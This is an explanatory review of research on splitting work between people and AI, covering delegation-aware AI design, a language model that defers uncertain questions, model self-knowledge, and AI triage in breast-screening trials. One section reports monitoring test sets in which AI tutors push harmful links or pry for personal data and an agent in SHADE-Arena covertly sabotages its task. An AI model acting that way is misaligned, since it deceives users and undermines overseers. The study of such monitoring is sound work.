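Suppose someone takes 100 trips, 60 for business and 40 personal. Business trips have fixed dates, so it is always right to buy the ticket immediately. For personal trips, it is right to buy immediately if fares are about to rise and to wait if they are about to fall. Fares are about to rise for half of the trips of each kind and fall for the other half. The traveller knows the kind of trip but not where fares are heading, and always buys immediately, which is right for all 60 business trips and 20 of the personal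 ones. The AI can predict fares but has no information about the kind of trip.

The designer can choose between two AIs:

| | AI built for overall accuracy | AI built for personal trips |
|---|---|---|
| When fares are about to rise | Buys | Buys |
| When fares are about to fall | Buys | Waits |
| Right decisions alone, out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Best use by the traveller | No gain from delegating | Delegate personal trips |
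| Right decisions together | 80 | 100 |

When fares are about to fall, 30 of the 50 trips are for business, so an AI that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by buying. This makes it more accurate than the other AI, but it makes exactly the same mistakes as the traveller. The other AI gets half of the business trips wrong, which does no harm because the traveller books those trips.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that a person working with the best AI for delegation can outperform a person working with the most accurate AI by an arbitrarily large margin. They measure how far a decision is from the ideal one, such as the highest price worth paying for an item, instead of counting right and wrong decisions, but the reasoning is the same.

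### Why the best AI is hard to find

Greenwood and colleagues show that the main task in designing the best AI is choosing the categories of look-alike items, such as personal trips, on which it should do well. Once the designer has chosen them, working out what the AI should do is easy.

The traveller in the example has two categories, so the designer can choose among four combinations of them, including both and neither. Someone who considers five yes-or-no facts about each trip has 32 categories, which gives the designer about 4.3 billion combinations. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, because a designer who could judge each category separately would have only 32 decisions to make. But the AI can't see the categories, so a policy that helps in one may hurt in another. For example, waiting when fares are about to fall is right for personal trips but wrong for business trips.

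The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. They find fast methods for some special cases, such as when either the person or the AI sees only a few facts. Another is when the facts that each of them sees are independent and each fact adds a fixed amount to the ideal decision, whatever the other facts are. The flights don't fit this second case, because the fare forecast matters only for personal trips.

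A designer can also release an AI, see which items people delegate to it, rebuild it for those items and repeat. In the flights example, the result depends on how the traveller uses the first AI, which is no better than they are on either kind of trip. If they happen to use it for personal trips, the designer will rebuild it to wait for falling fares, which is the best design. If they use it for business trips to save time, the designer will never change it, because it is already perfect on those trips. In the researchers' simulations, this process often produced a good AI but not always the best one.

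The approach relies on the model's assumption that people know whether they or the AI will do better in each category, and the researchers tested it only in simulation. An AI built for people who delegate well can be a worse choice for people who don't. For example, someone who sees the second AI book personal trips perfectly might also hand over their business trips, as some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did with mathematics problems. They would then get 70 trips right, 10 fewer than without the AI. Handing everything to the first AI would not lower their total.

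### How much of the gap the remedies closed

Of these studies, only *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports how well the best possible division of work between people and AI would have done, and only for the estate agents. That division would have had an average error of €92,450, so seeing the explanation closed 62% of the gap between the agents' average error without it and the best possible result.

That share is less impressive than it looks, because agents would have closed 91% of the gap by handing every apartment to the AI, which had an average error of €113,524 working alone. Even on the apartments that agents kept after seeing the explanation, the AI would have been off by about €140,000 on average, less than half the agents' own average error.

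In Cologne, where the person and the AI were closer in ability, enforcing a rule closed about 18% of the gap, slightly more than the 15% that delegating everything would have closed. Spitzer and colleagues don't report the best possible division, and He and colleagues found no significant overall gain.

Redesigning the AI can change the best possible division of work between person and AI. In the flight example, the best division gets 80 trips right with the AI built for overall accuracy and 100 with the one built for personal trips. Training the traveller to delegate better could not get them past 80 with the more accurate AI, because that AI is also wrong on every trip the traveller gets wrong.

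## A language model that passes uncertain questions to people

In Cologne, accuracy rose to 87% when the AI decided which images to pass to people. It is less clear whether a general language model can tell which questions to pass on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025.

The researchers took 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets. They recruited 424 people through Prolific, from a pool of workers with experience evaluating AI, and excluded four who failed attention checks. The others answered about 18 questions each, and every question went to at least three people. Participants could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the scores for people working without GPT-5-mini may include some help from other models.

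The researchers dropped one test set because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right, which left people almost nothing to correct. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, they used 634 to set up the division of work and 952 to test it. In the table, the human answer is the majority answer of three people.

| What the questions tested | Test questions | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
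| Understanding a long story | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert knowledge in many fields | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting an AI assistant that is up to something | 184 | 65.8% | 73.4% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

A single person did worse than the majority, at 43.5%.

### From confidence to a decision

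The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time, from 0 to 1. Its most common answer counted as its final one, and its final confidence was the average stated confidence over the attempts that gave that answer. The researchers also tried using the share of attempts that gave the final answer as the confidence score, but this predicted right answers slightly less well.

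The model's stated confidence was off by 18 points on average. The researchers corrected it using how often the model had been right at each confidence level on the 634 set-up questions. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence had been right 70% of the time, the correction would turn 90% into 70%. The correction cut the average error to 8 points. It keeps the questions in the same order, so it improves calibration but has almost no effect on discrimination.

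Like the rule in Cologne, the simplest rule passed a question to people when the AI's corrected confidence fell below a cut-off. For each type of question, the researchers tried every cut-off on the set-up questions and kept the one that gave the most correct answers. Other rules also used people's reported confidence. One switched to the people's answer only when the AI's confidence was below one cut-off and the people's was above another. A rule like that doesn't save people any work, because they have to answer a question before their confidence is known.

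The best rules got 69.3% of the 952 questions right, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. They gained four questions, three about finding facts and one about science, and the simplest rule gained three questions. All the rules left 93% to 99% of the questions with the AI. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain may well be zero.

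### Hard for the model and hard for people

The AI was wrong and the people's answer was right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of work would have scored only about 78%. The researchers also fault the model's confidence, which they say was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers.

That goes too far for most of the questions. The researchers picked out the questions on which the model was least confident, the bottom tenth of most test sets and the bottom fifth of the puzzles. Adding up their results for the separate test sets gives this:

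| | Test questions | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious assistants, all | 184 | 66% | 73% |
| Suspicious assistants, AI least confident | 17 | 53% | 82% |
| Everything else, all | 768 | 46% | 68% |
| Everything else, AI least confident | 105 | 32% | 30% |

On everything except the suspicious assistants, the model was right less than half as often when it was least confident, so its low confidence was a sign that it was likely to be wrong. But people found those questions hard too, and passing all 105 to them would have added two right answers.

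Only the people got the right answer on about 85 of the 952 test questions, if the 8.9% holds for the test questions alone. Only 19 of these were among the 122 questions on which the model was least confident. The model was more confident about the other 66 or so, so a rule based on its confidence could pass them to people only by also passing on many questions that the model would have got right.

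The researchers' criticism is fair for the questions about suspicious assistants, which showed people a conversation or a record of an AI at work and asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In some, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to get its user to click on a harmful link. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating the model's confidence, and none had a discrimination above 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

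In SHADE-Arena, one of the three test sets of this kind, an AI agent sometimes carries out a harmful task alongside its normal one. The people and the model disagreed on 60% of the records, which the researchers see as a great opportunity for complementarity. But the agent had sabotaged its work in 71 of the 106 records, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored 67%. The model scored 58% and the people 42%. Two judges who both do worse than always answering "suspicious" will often disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

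More promisingly, some mistakes followed a pattern. The fact-finding questions that only people got right all needed a single search, while the model was better at chaining several facts together. With the tutors, people noticed attempts to extract personal information, and the model noticed suspicious links. A system could therefore divide the work by type of question instead of by confidence, but the researchers found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards and didn't test such a rule.

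### Why the image network gained more

Passing questions to people gains one right answer for every question passed on that only people get right. It loses one for every question passed on that only the AI gets right. For 100 items, the two studies compare as follows:

| | Image network | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 77 | 69 |
| People alone | 72 | 50 |
| Only people right | 13 | 9 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 28 |
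| Best possible division | 90 | 78 |
| Result when the AI delegated | 87 | 69 |

Suppose both systems pass people 60% of the items that only people get right and 20% of those that only the AI gets right. The image network gains about 4 items (0.6 × 13 − 0.2 × 18). GPT-5-mini chooses items equally well but gains nothing (0.6 × 9 − 0.2 × 28 is slightly less than zero), because people are so far behind it.

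GPT-5-mini could still have gained 9 points by passing people exactly the 31 questions it got wrong. People would have answered 9 of them correctly, and it would have kept all its own right answers. The gap between people and the AI ruled out a larger gain, but GPT-5-mini missed nearly all of those 9 points because it was poor at recognizing which questions it would get wrong. The image network handed over 22 of its 23 mistakes and gained 10 of a possible 13 points.

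The gap was also smaller in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which the researchers used to plan their own. In that study, the AI scored 87.7%, people scored 80.6%, and the two combined scored 89.3%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini, so people like these participants would be further behind them. Experts might do better on the science questions, where the participants scored 44%.

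### Helping people with the questions passed to them

The researchers then tried to improve people's accuracy on the questions the model was least confident about. They showed 46 new participants the model's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

People beat the AI here by only two answers out of 366. The rise from 28.4% is for individuals, and the majority answer improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four questions. Individuals improved by 17 points on the questions that the AI alone got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, and the 5-point gain could be chance. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Using the assisted answers in the full test again gave 69.3%.

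In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and asked people only about those on which its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined the answers into a final one. This worked on the fact-finding questions, where each fact could be looked up separately. The score on these was 55%, compared with 45% for people and 30% for the AI, although there were only 20 such questions.

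Passing uncertain questions to people only works if the model understands the task. The method got all 17 questions about suspicious assistants wrong. In one conversation, a tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a harmful link. The model split this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. It was confident about the gardening, so it had little reason to ask for help. Someone guessing yes or no would almost certainly have got at least one of the 17 right, so the model's final answers probably didn't address whether the assistant was suspicious.

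### Predicting success before starting

GPT-5-mini rated its confidence in answers it had already given, but for a job that takes hours, it would be more useful to know beforehand whether the model will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models improved.

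In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could accept or decline each one, and an accepted contract earned it $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

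GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and ended up with a profit of about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. It could already do that to some degree and mainly needed a different cut-off, like the shop owner whose confidence ran from 80% to 95%.

Every model's decisions roughly matched its estimates. If a model is consistently overconfident, a designer can correct for it, as the researchers did with GPT-5-mini.

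Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs, with up to 70 steps for each, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, but by the later steps it distinguished the two less well than at the start. Only four of the ten models gave significantly better estimates after finishing than after the first step. An agent that asks for help only when it judges that it is stuck may therefore ask too late or never.

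The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the first two experiments so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances of solving it. Earlier work points to some progress over time. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that 20 early models recognized the limits of their knowledge to some extent but were well behind people. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and large enough models showed a sense of how much they knew.

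### Guessing instead of declining

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its test of factual knowledge, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lets models decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

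If a system passed a question to a person whenever the model declined to answer, the person would never see 59% of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share would be only 4%. The image network also kept about 4% of its own mistakes.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge. The firm's net score accounts for this by rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. Argon isn't among the top three on that score, where third place is 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, Argon must have got fewer than half the questions right.

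The same assumption lets us compare two models as partners for a person. Out of 100 questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 36. Someone who can answer half of the remaining questions would reach 73 correct answers with Claude and 77 with Gemini, although Claude gets more right on its own. The totals would be equal for someone who can answer about a third of the remaining questions. The participants who worked with GPT-5-mini got about a third of the questions it was least confident about right, so the two models might be equally good for them.

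How often a model guesses can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

### Agents that ask people for help

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can also request one missing fact from a person and then continue the task itself. This requires it to detect what is missing and whether that matters for the task.

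*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats passing questions to people as a problem of limited human attention. In one experiment, an agent has to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but the person who assigned the job hasn't said how soon the delivery is needed. The agent can search documents for the deadline, work on the parts of the job that don't depend on it, or ask. A separate policy chooses among these options and decides which question the person answers, so the system doesn't rely on the language model to judge its own uncertainty. In the experiment, a script that always gives the correct deadline stands in for the person.

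In *From Questions to Decisions*, Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which the request was incomplete or the information was out of date. Some missing facts would change the best plan, while others, worded similarly, would not. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they did only slightly better than if they had asked without knowing which facts mattered.

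The researchers also recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it. A simulated user left out that fact only 7% of the time, so tests with simulated people can make asking for help look more effective than it is.

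## Software that decides which medical scans doctors read

In Cologne, the researchers applied the AI's rule for dividing the work to answers that people had already given. In actual breast-cancer screening, software has decided how many doctors read a woman's scan and, in one trial, whether any doctor needed to read it.

In the UK and much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and disagreements go to another expert or a meeting. Screening finds cancer in roughly 5 to 7 women per 1,000, so nearly all readings confirm that a scan is normal. Radiologists are also in short supply, so it is tempting to let software pick which scans need a radiologist.

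Studies in this area often report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screening finds, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

### From a score to a number of readers

Transpara, a program from the company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the scans most likely to show cancer. A Swedish and a Spanish trial used the same version of it but attached different consequences to the scores:

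| Arrangement | Score | Radiologists who read the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | No score | Two |
| Swedish trial | 1–9 | One |
| | 10 | Two |
| Spanish trial | 1–7 | None |
| | 8–10 | Two |

So the company supplies the score, and the people running the screening choose the cut-off.

The score measures the risk of cancer, not the software's confidence in a verdict. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), about 70% of the Spanish scans scored between 1 and 7, so each score seems to cover roughly a tenth of scans. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so more than nine in ten of those with the top score are healthy. Only low scores, which indicate a normal scan, can be nearly conclusive. Both rules reduce the number of doctors who read low-scoring scans, and neither lets the software diagnose cancer by itself.

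The same cut-off can also give different results after the company updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the older version would have sent about 13% of those cancers to a single reader, and the newer one about half as many. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that screening had missed.

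### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

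The table's figures for cancers found at screening and for workload come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The rest come from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
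| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

A specificity of 98.5% means that 1.5% of healthy women in each group got a false alarm. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had also found a rate of 1.5% in both groups.

The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, which the trial doesn't establish. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only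 as description.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Based on the rates in the table, the AI group had about 75 more of those and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers to find, so without AI, most of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for the next two years. Doctors may have caught them early enough to help, or some may never have caused harm. The position paper favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Further screenings of the same women will make the answer clearer.

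### What the trial cannot separate

The 44% reduction in readings is the more useful figure for judging how the work was divided. If standard screening takes two readings per scan, the AI group had about 1.12, so roughly seven in eight scans had one reader instead of two. The trial showed no sign that this led to more missed cancers.

The trial can't separate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reader from the effect of the software's other help, because it also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans scored 10 had two readers in both groups, and the others had fewer readers with AI, so the change in the number of readers can't by itself explain the extra cancers found. Those must have been found because of the marks, because readers paid closer attention to scans they knew were high-risk, or because readers were less tired.

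Separating these effects would take at least two more groups of women. In one, two radiologists would read every scan with the software's marks. In the other, the software would choose the number of readers but show them nothing. A third group, with second readers assigned at random, would help show whether the score picks the right scans or whether one reader with marks is good enough for any scan.

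*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This did better than two readers alone, so the software's score can be useful even without marks on the scan. But the software was an extra reader on every scan and didn't replace either radiologist.

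### Scans that no one needs to read

The Spanish trial tested the step that MASAI avoided, treating low-scoring scans as normal without a radiologist reading them. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto summarises them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. For each of the 31,301 women in the trial, the researchers compared the result of standard reading by two radiologists with that of the AI strategy, in which two radiologists read only the scans scored 8 to 10, with the AI's support.

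The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but also raised the share of women called back for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%. In this group, that means about 31 more cancers found and about 220 more women called back. About one in seven of the extra recalls turned out to be cancer, the same proportion as among the usual recalls.

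Radiologists read the high-scoring scans with AI support, so here too the gain mixes two effects. The gain must come from the scans that people still read, because the software can't find a cancer in a scan it has declared normal. Standard double reading ran alongside, which protected the women but means the trial shows only how the AI strategy would have sorted them, not what happens in a screening service where nobody looks at the low-scoring scans. Radiologists who knew that every scan was high-risk might read differently, and over time they would see few ordinary scans for comparison.

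### Leaving the uncertain scans to radiologists

Transpara's scores reduce reading work only for low-scoring scans. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed using both low and high scores in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their network gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. The system calls scans below a lower cut-off normal and scans above an upper cut-off suspicious, and radiologists decide on the rest.

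The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of past scans and tested them on others. In their main setting, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal scans scored below the upper one. They had 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. The hardest test used 82,851 scans from two sites whose data had played no part in building the network:

| | Scans correctly cleared without a radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
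|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, set to raise fewer alarms | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, set to find more cancers | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two together were better than either alone. As with the image network in Cologne, this was because the AI's mistakes were concentrated among the scans where its confidence was low, and it passed those to radiologists.

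If 100,000 women come for screening and 600 have a cancer that double reading would find, using the cut-offs in the last row instead of those in the row above would catch about 39 more of those cancers but send about 4,900 more false alarms to the consensus meeting. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy woman, which accuracy figures don't measure. Leibig and colleagues leave that judgement to each screening programme.

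The test used only past data. The researchers combined the software's classifications of the clear-cut scans with the radiologists' original decisions on the rest, and assumed that nobody would overrule the software. They also counted only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had found, so the study can't show how the system would handle cancers that both had missed. Vara, the company developing the software, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

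### Learning from doctors' past decisions

Cut-offs are hard to choose when there are few cancers to learn from, because many pairs of cut-offs can fit those cases equally well. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023. Most of CoDoC's developers worked at Google or DeepMind. CoDoC uses the score from an existing diagnostic program, not the scan itself, to decide whether to accept the program's verdict or ask a doctor. Its users don't need to be able to alter that program.

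To learn this, CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the program's score, the doctor's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. When the program would classify a scan as cancer, a doctor's opinion changes the result only if the doctor judges the scan normal. That helps if the woman is healthy and harms her if she has cancer. Suppose that among 1,000 past scans with scores close to a certain value, the doctor correctly cleared 900 healthy women but missed 4 cancers. If missing a cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, using the doctor's opinion prevents 900 false alarms and does as much harm as 400, so CoDoC refers such scans to a doctor. If it is as bad as 300, the harm equals 1,200 false alarms, and CoDoC uses the program's result.

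CoDoC makes this comparison at every score. It also smooths the counts so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result. With plenty of past cases, CoDoC gave almost the same results as Leibig and colleagues' search for cut-offs, but it did better on an American data set with only 26 cancers to learn from.

On past scans from 25,856 British women, the normal procedure of two readers and an arbiter found 67.6% of cancers with a specificity of 96.1%. Sensitivity is lower than in the German study because the researchers counted every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. When CoDoC referred scans to that procedure, it could be set to find 71.0% of cancers at a specificity of 95.1%, or 68.3% at 96.9%. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities imply a fall of about a fifth at the second setting.

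CoDoC also referred scans of women over 70 to doctors more often. The diagnostic program did worse on this group, and CoDoC detected this from the scores without age data. It recovered much of the lost accuracy but still didn't outperform the doctors on these scans.

The researchers tested CoDoC for tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh and five commercial programs. It reduced false alarms for three of the programs without losing sensitivity, but it couldn't improve on the two strongest, which were better than the radiologists on both measures. To see whether any rule could, the researchers trained a more flexible version on the same cases they tested it on, and it still gained almost nothing. Like GPT-5-mini, these two programs had little to gain from deferring to people who performed worse than they did, at least when the program's own score was the only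 guide to when to defer.

All of these results come from past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical. The calculations assume that doctors would read the referred scans exactly as they did when those scans were mixed in with all the others.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's estimate

Both referral systems hide the AI's opinion from the radiologist on the scans they refer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to do so. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients. They saw some cases with the AI's estimate of whether a condition was present, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, so they measured agreement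 with experts, not with a confirmed diagnosis.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy. AI support improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and lowered it when the AI was unsure.

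The researchers explain this with a formula that adds up log odds, as Kong and colleagues' model does:

log odds with AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × the radiologist's own log odds

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, a rational radiologist would give both full weight, so *b* (the weight on the AI's evidence) and *d* (the weight on the radiologist's prior assessment) would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely and then sees AI evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The radiologist's probability would rise to 69% with full weights, but it rises only to 34% with the estimated ones.

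Radiologists who give the AI too little weight lose some of its benefit, but they can't do worse than they would without it, because they still adjust their judgment in the right direction. The harm came from correlation neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's judgment as independent of their own even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Besides counting shared evidence twice, this mistake can push a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI estimates a 30% chance for a particular patient. Taken alone, that estimate is a reason for more concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a worrying shadow, and the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays with similar shadows, then 30% should be reassuring. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own becomes more worried instead. In the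 researchers' model, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist the wrong way in 22.5% of the readings, and in those readings the radiologists did worse with AI than without it.

### Why most cases should go to one side

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its estimate. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing the estimate. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI support. An assisted radiologist was therefore the best choice in few cases.

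The division of cases depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, in line with the radiologists' own decisions. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, most of them without AI support. At the most accurate setting, this division made fewer errors than radiologists alone and saved $4.90 per case.

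If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, assisted reading would have been the best choice for many more cases. The conclusion therefore depends on mistakes that training might reduce. Also, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI. Other work found that experience and skill didn't predict the gain. If Martin's finding holds, metaknowledge matters even when people get the AI's answer before deciding.

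In the Swedish trial, by contrast, screening found more cancers when radiologists used AI support. The kind of help the AI gave may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a percentage, which they could only believe or doubt, whereas a mark on a mammogram shows radiologists where to look so they can judge for themselves. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than the conditions in the chest X-rays were, so prompting radiologists to look again may help more than giving them another opinion. No experiment has compared the two kinds of help on the same scans, so this explanation remains a guess.

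### Where the rules still require a reader

Trials of this software have moved faster than the rules. Germany's screening programme has two radiologists read each scan independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States, most AI tools that the regulator has approved for clinical decisions support a doctor rather than work alone, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The Spanish researchers asked for more work on the legal and safety questions before anyone leaves low-risk scans unread, including who is responsible if one of those scans shows a cancer.

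Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that Britain's National Screening Committee doesn't recommend AI for the health service's breast screening and has raised concerns about the evidence. The study it covers tried 17 ways of fitting AI into the British procedure. The best used AI both to replace one of the two readers and as an extra check, so a person would still read every scan.

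*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes Google's test of a similar replacement in British screening. The AI found more invasive cancers than human readers, raised fewer false alarms, and detected 25% of the cancers that had been discovered between screenings. But according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when the AI replaced one of the two readers than when both were human. Arbitration therefore offsets some of the reading that the AI saves, and the scans that need it are the hardest to judge.

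## Whether the AI should decide who does what

In the screening trials, software sorted the scans, but people had decided how scans with each score would be handled. Dividing the work means making a rule, such as having radiologists read the scans scored 8 to 10, and then applying it to each item. The arguments for putting the AI in charge mostly support letting it apply the rule, while several of the objections are about who makes the rule.

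In the Cologne study, letting the AI sort the images raised accuracy and left people far fewer to look at. The gain depends on how well the AI can identify its own mistakes, and with GPT-5-mini there was almost no gain. In both cases the researchers did the sorting afterwards, so the results don't show how people respond when an AI assigns them work.

### People who got their work from an AI

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), an AI chose which distorted pictures people would classify into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. One part of the AI classified each picture, and another part, trained on earlier human answers, estimated how likely a person was to get it right. If this estimate was higher than the AI's confidence in its own answer, the picture went to a person. The AI therefore compared *h* with *a* for every picture, whereas the Cologne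 rule used people's average in place of *h*.

The participants came from Prolific, and 196 remained after attention checks. Each classified 20 pictures for $1.50. One group got pictures that the AI had delegated to them, and they knew this. A second group also got delegated pictures but didn't know where they came from. A third group got pictures picked at random.

| | Knew the AI had delegated | Didn't know | Random pictures |
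|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

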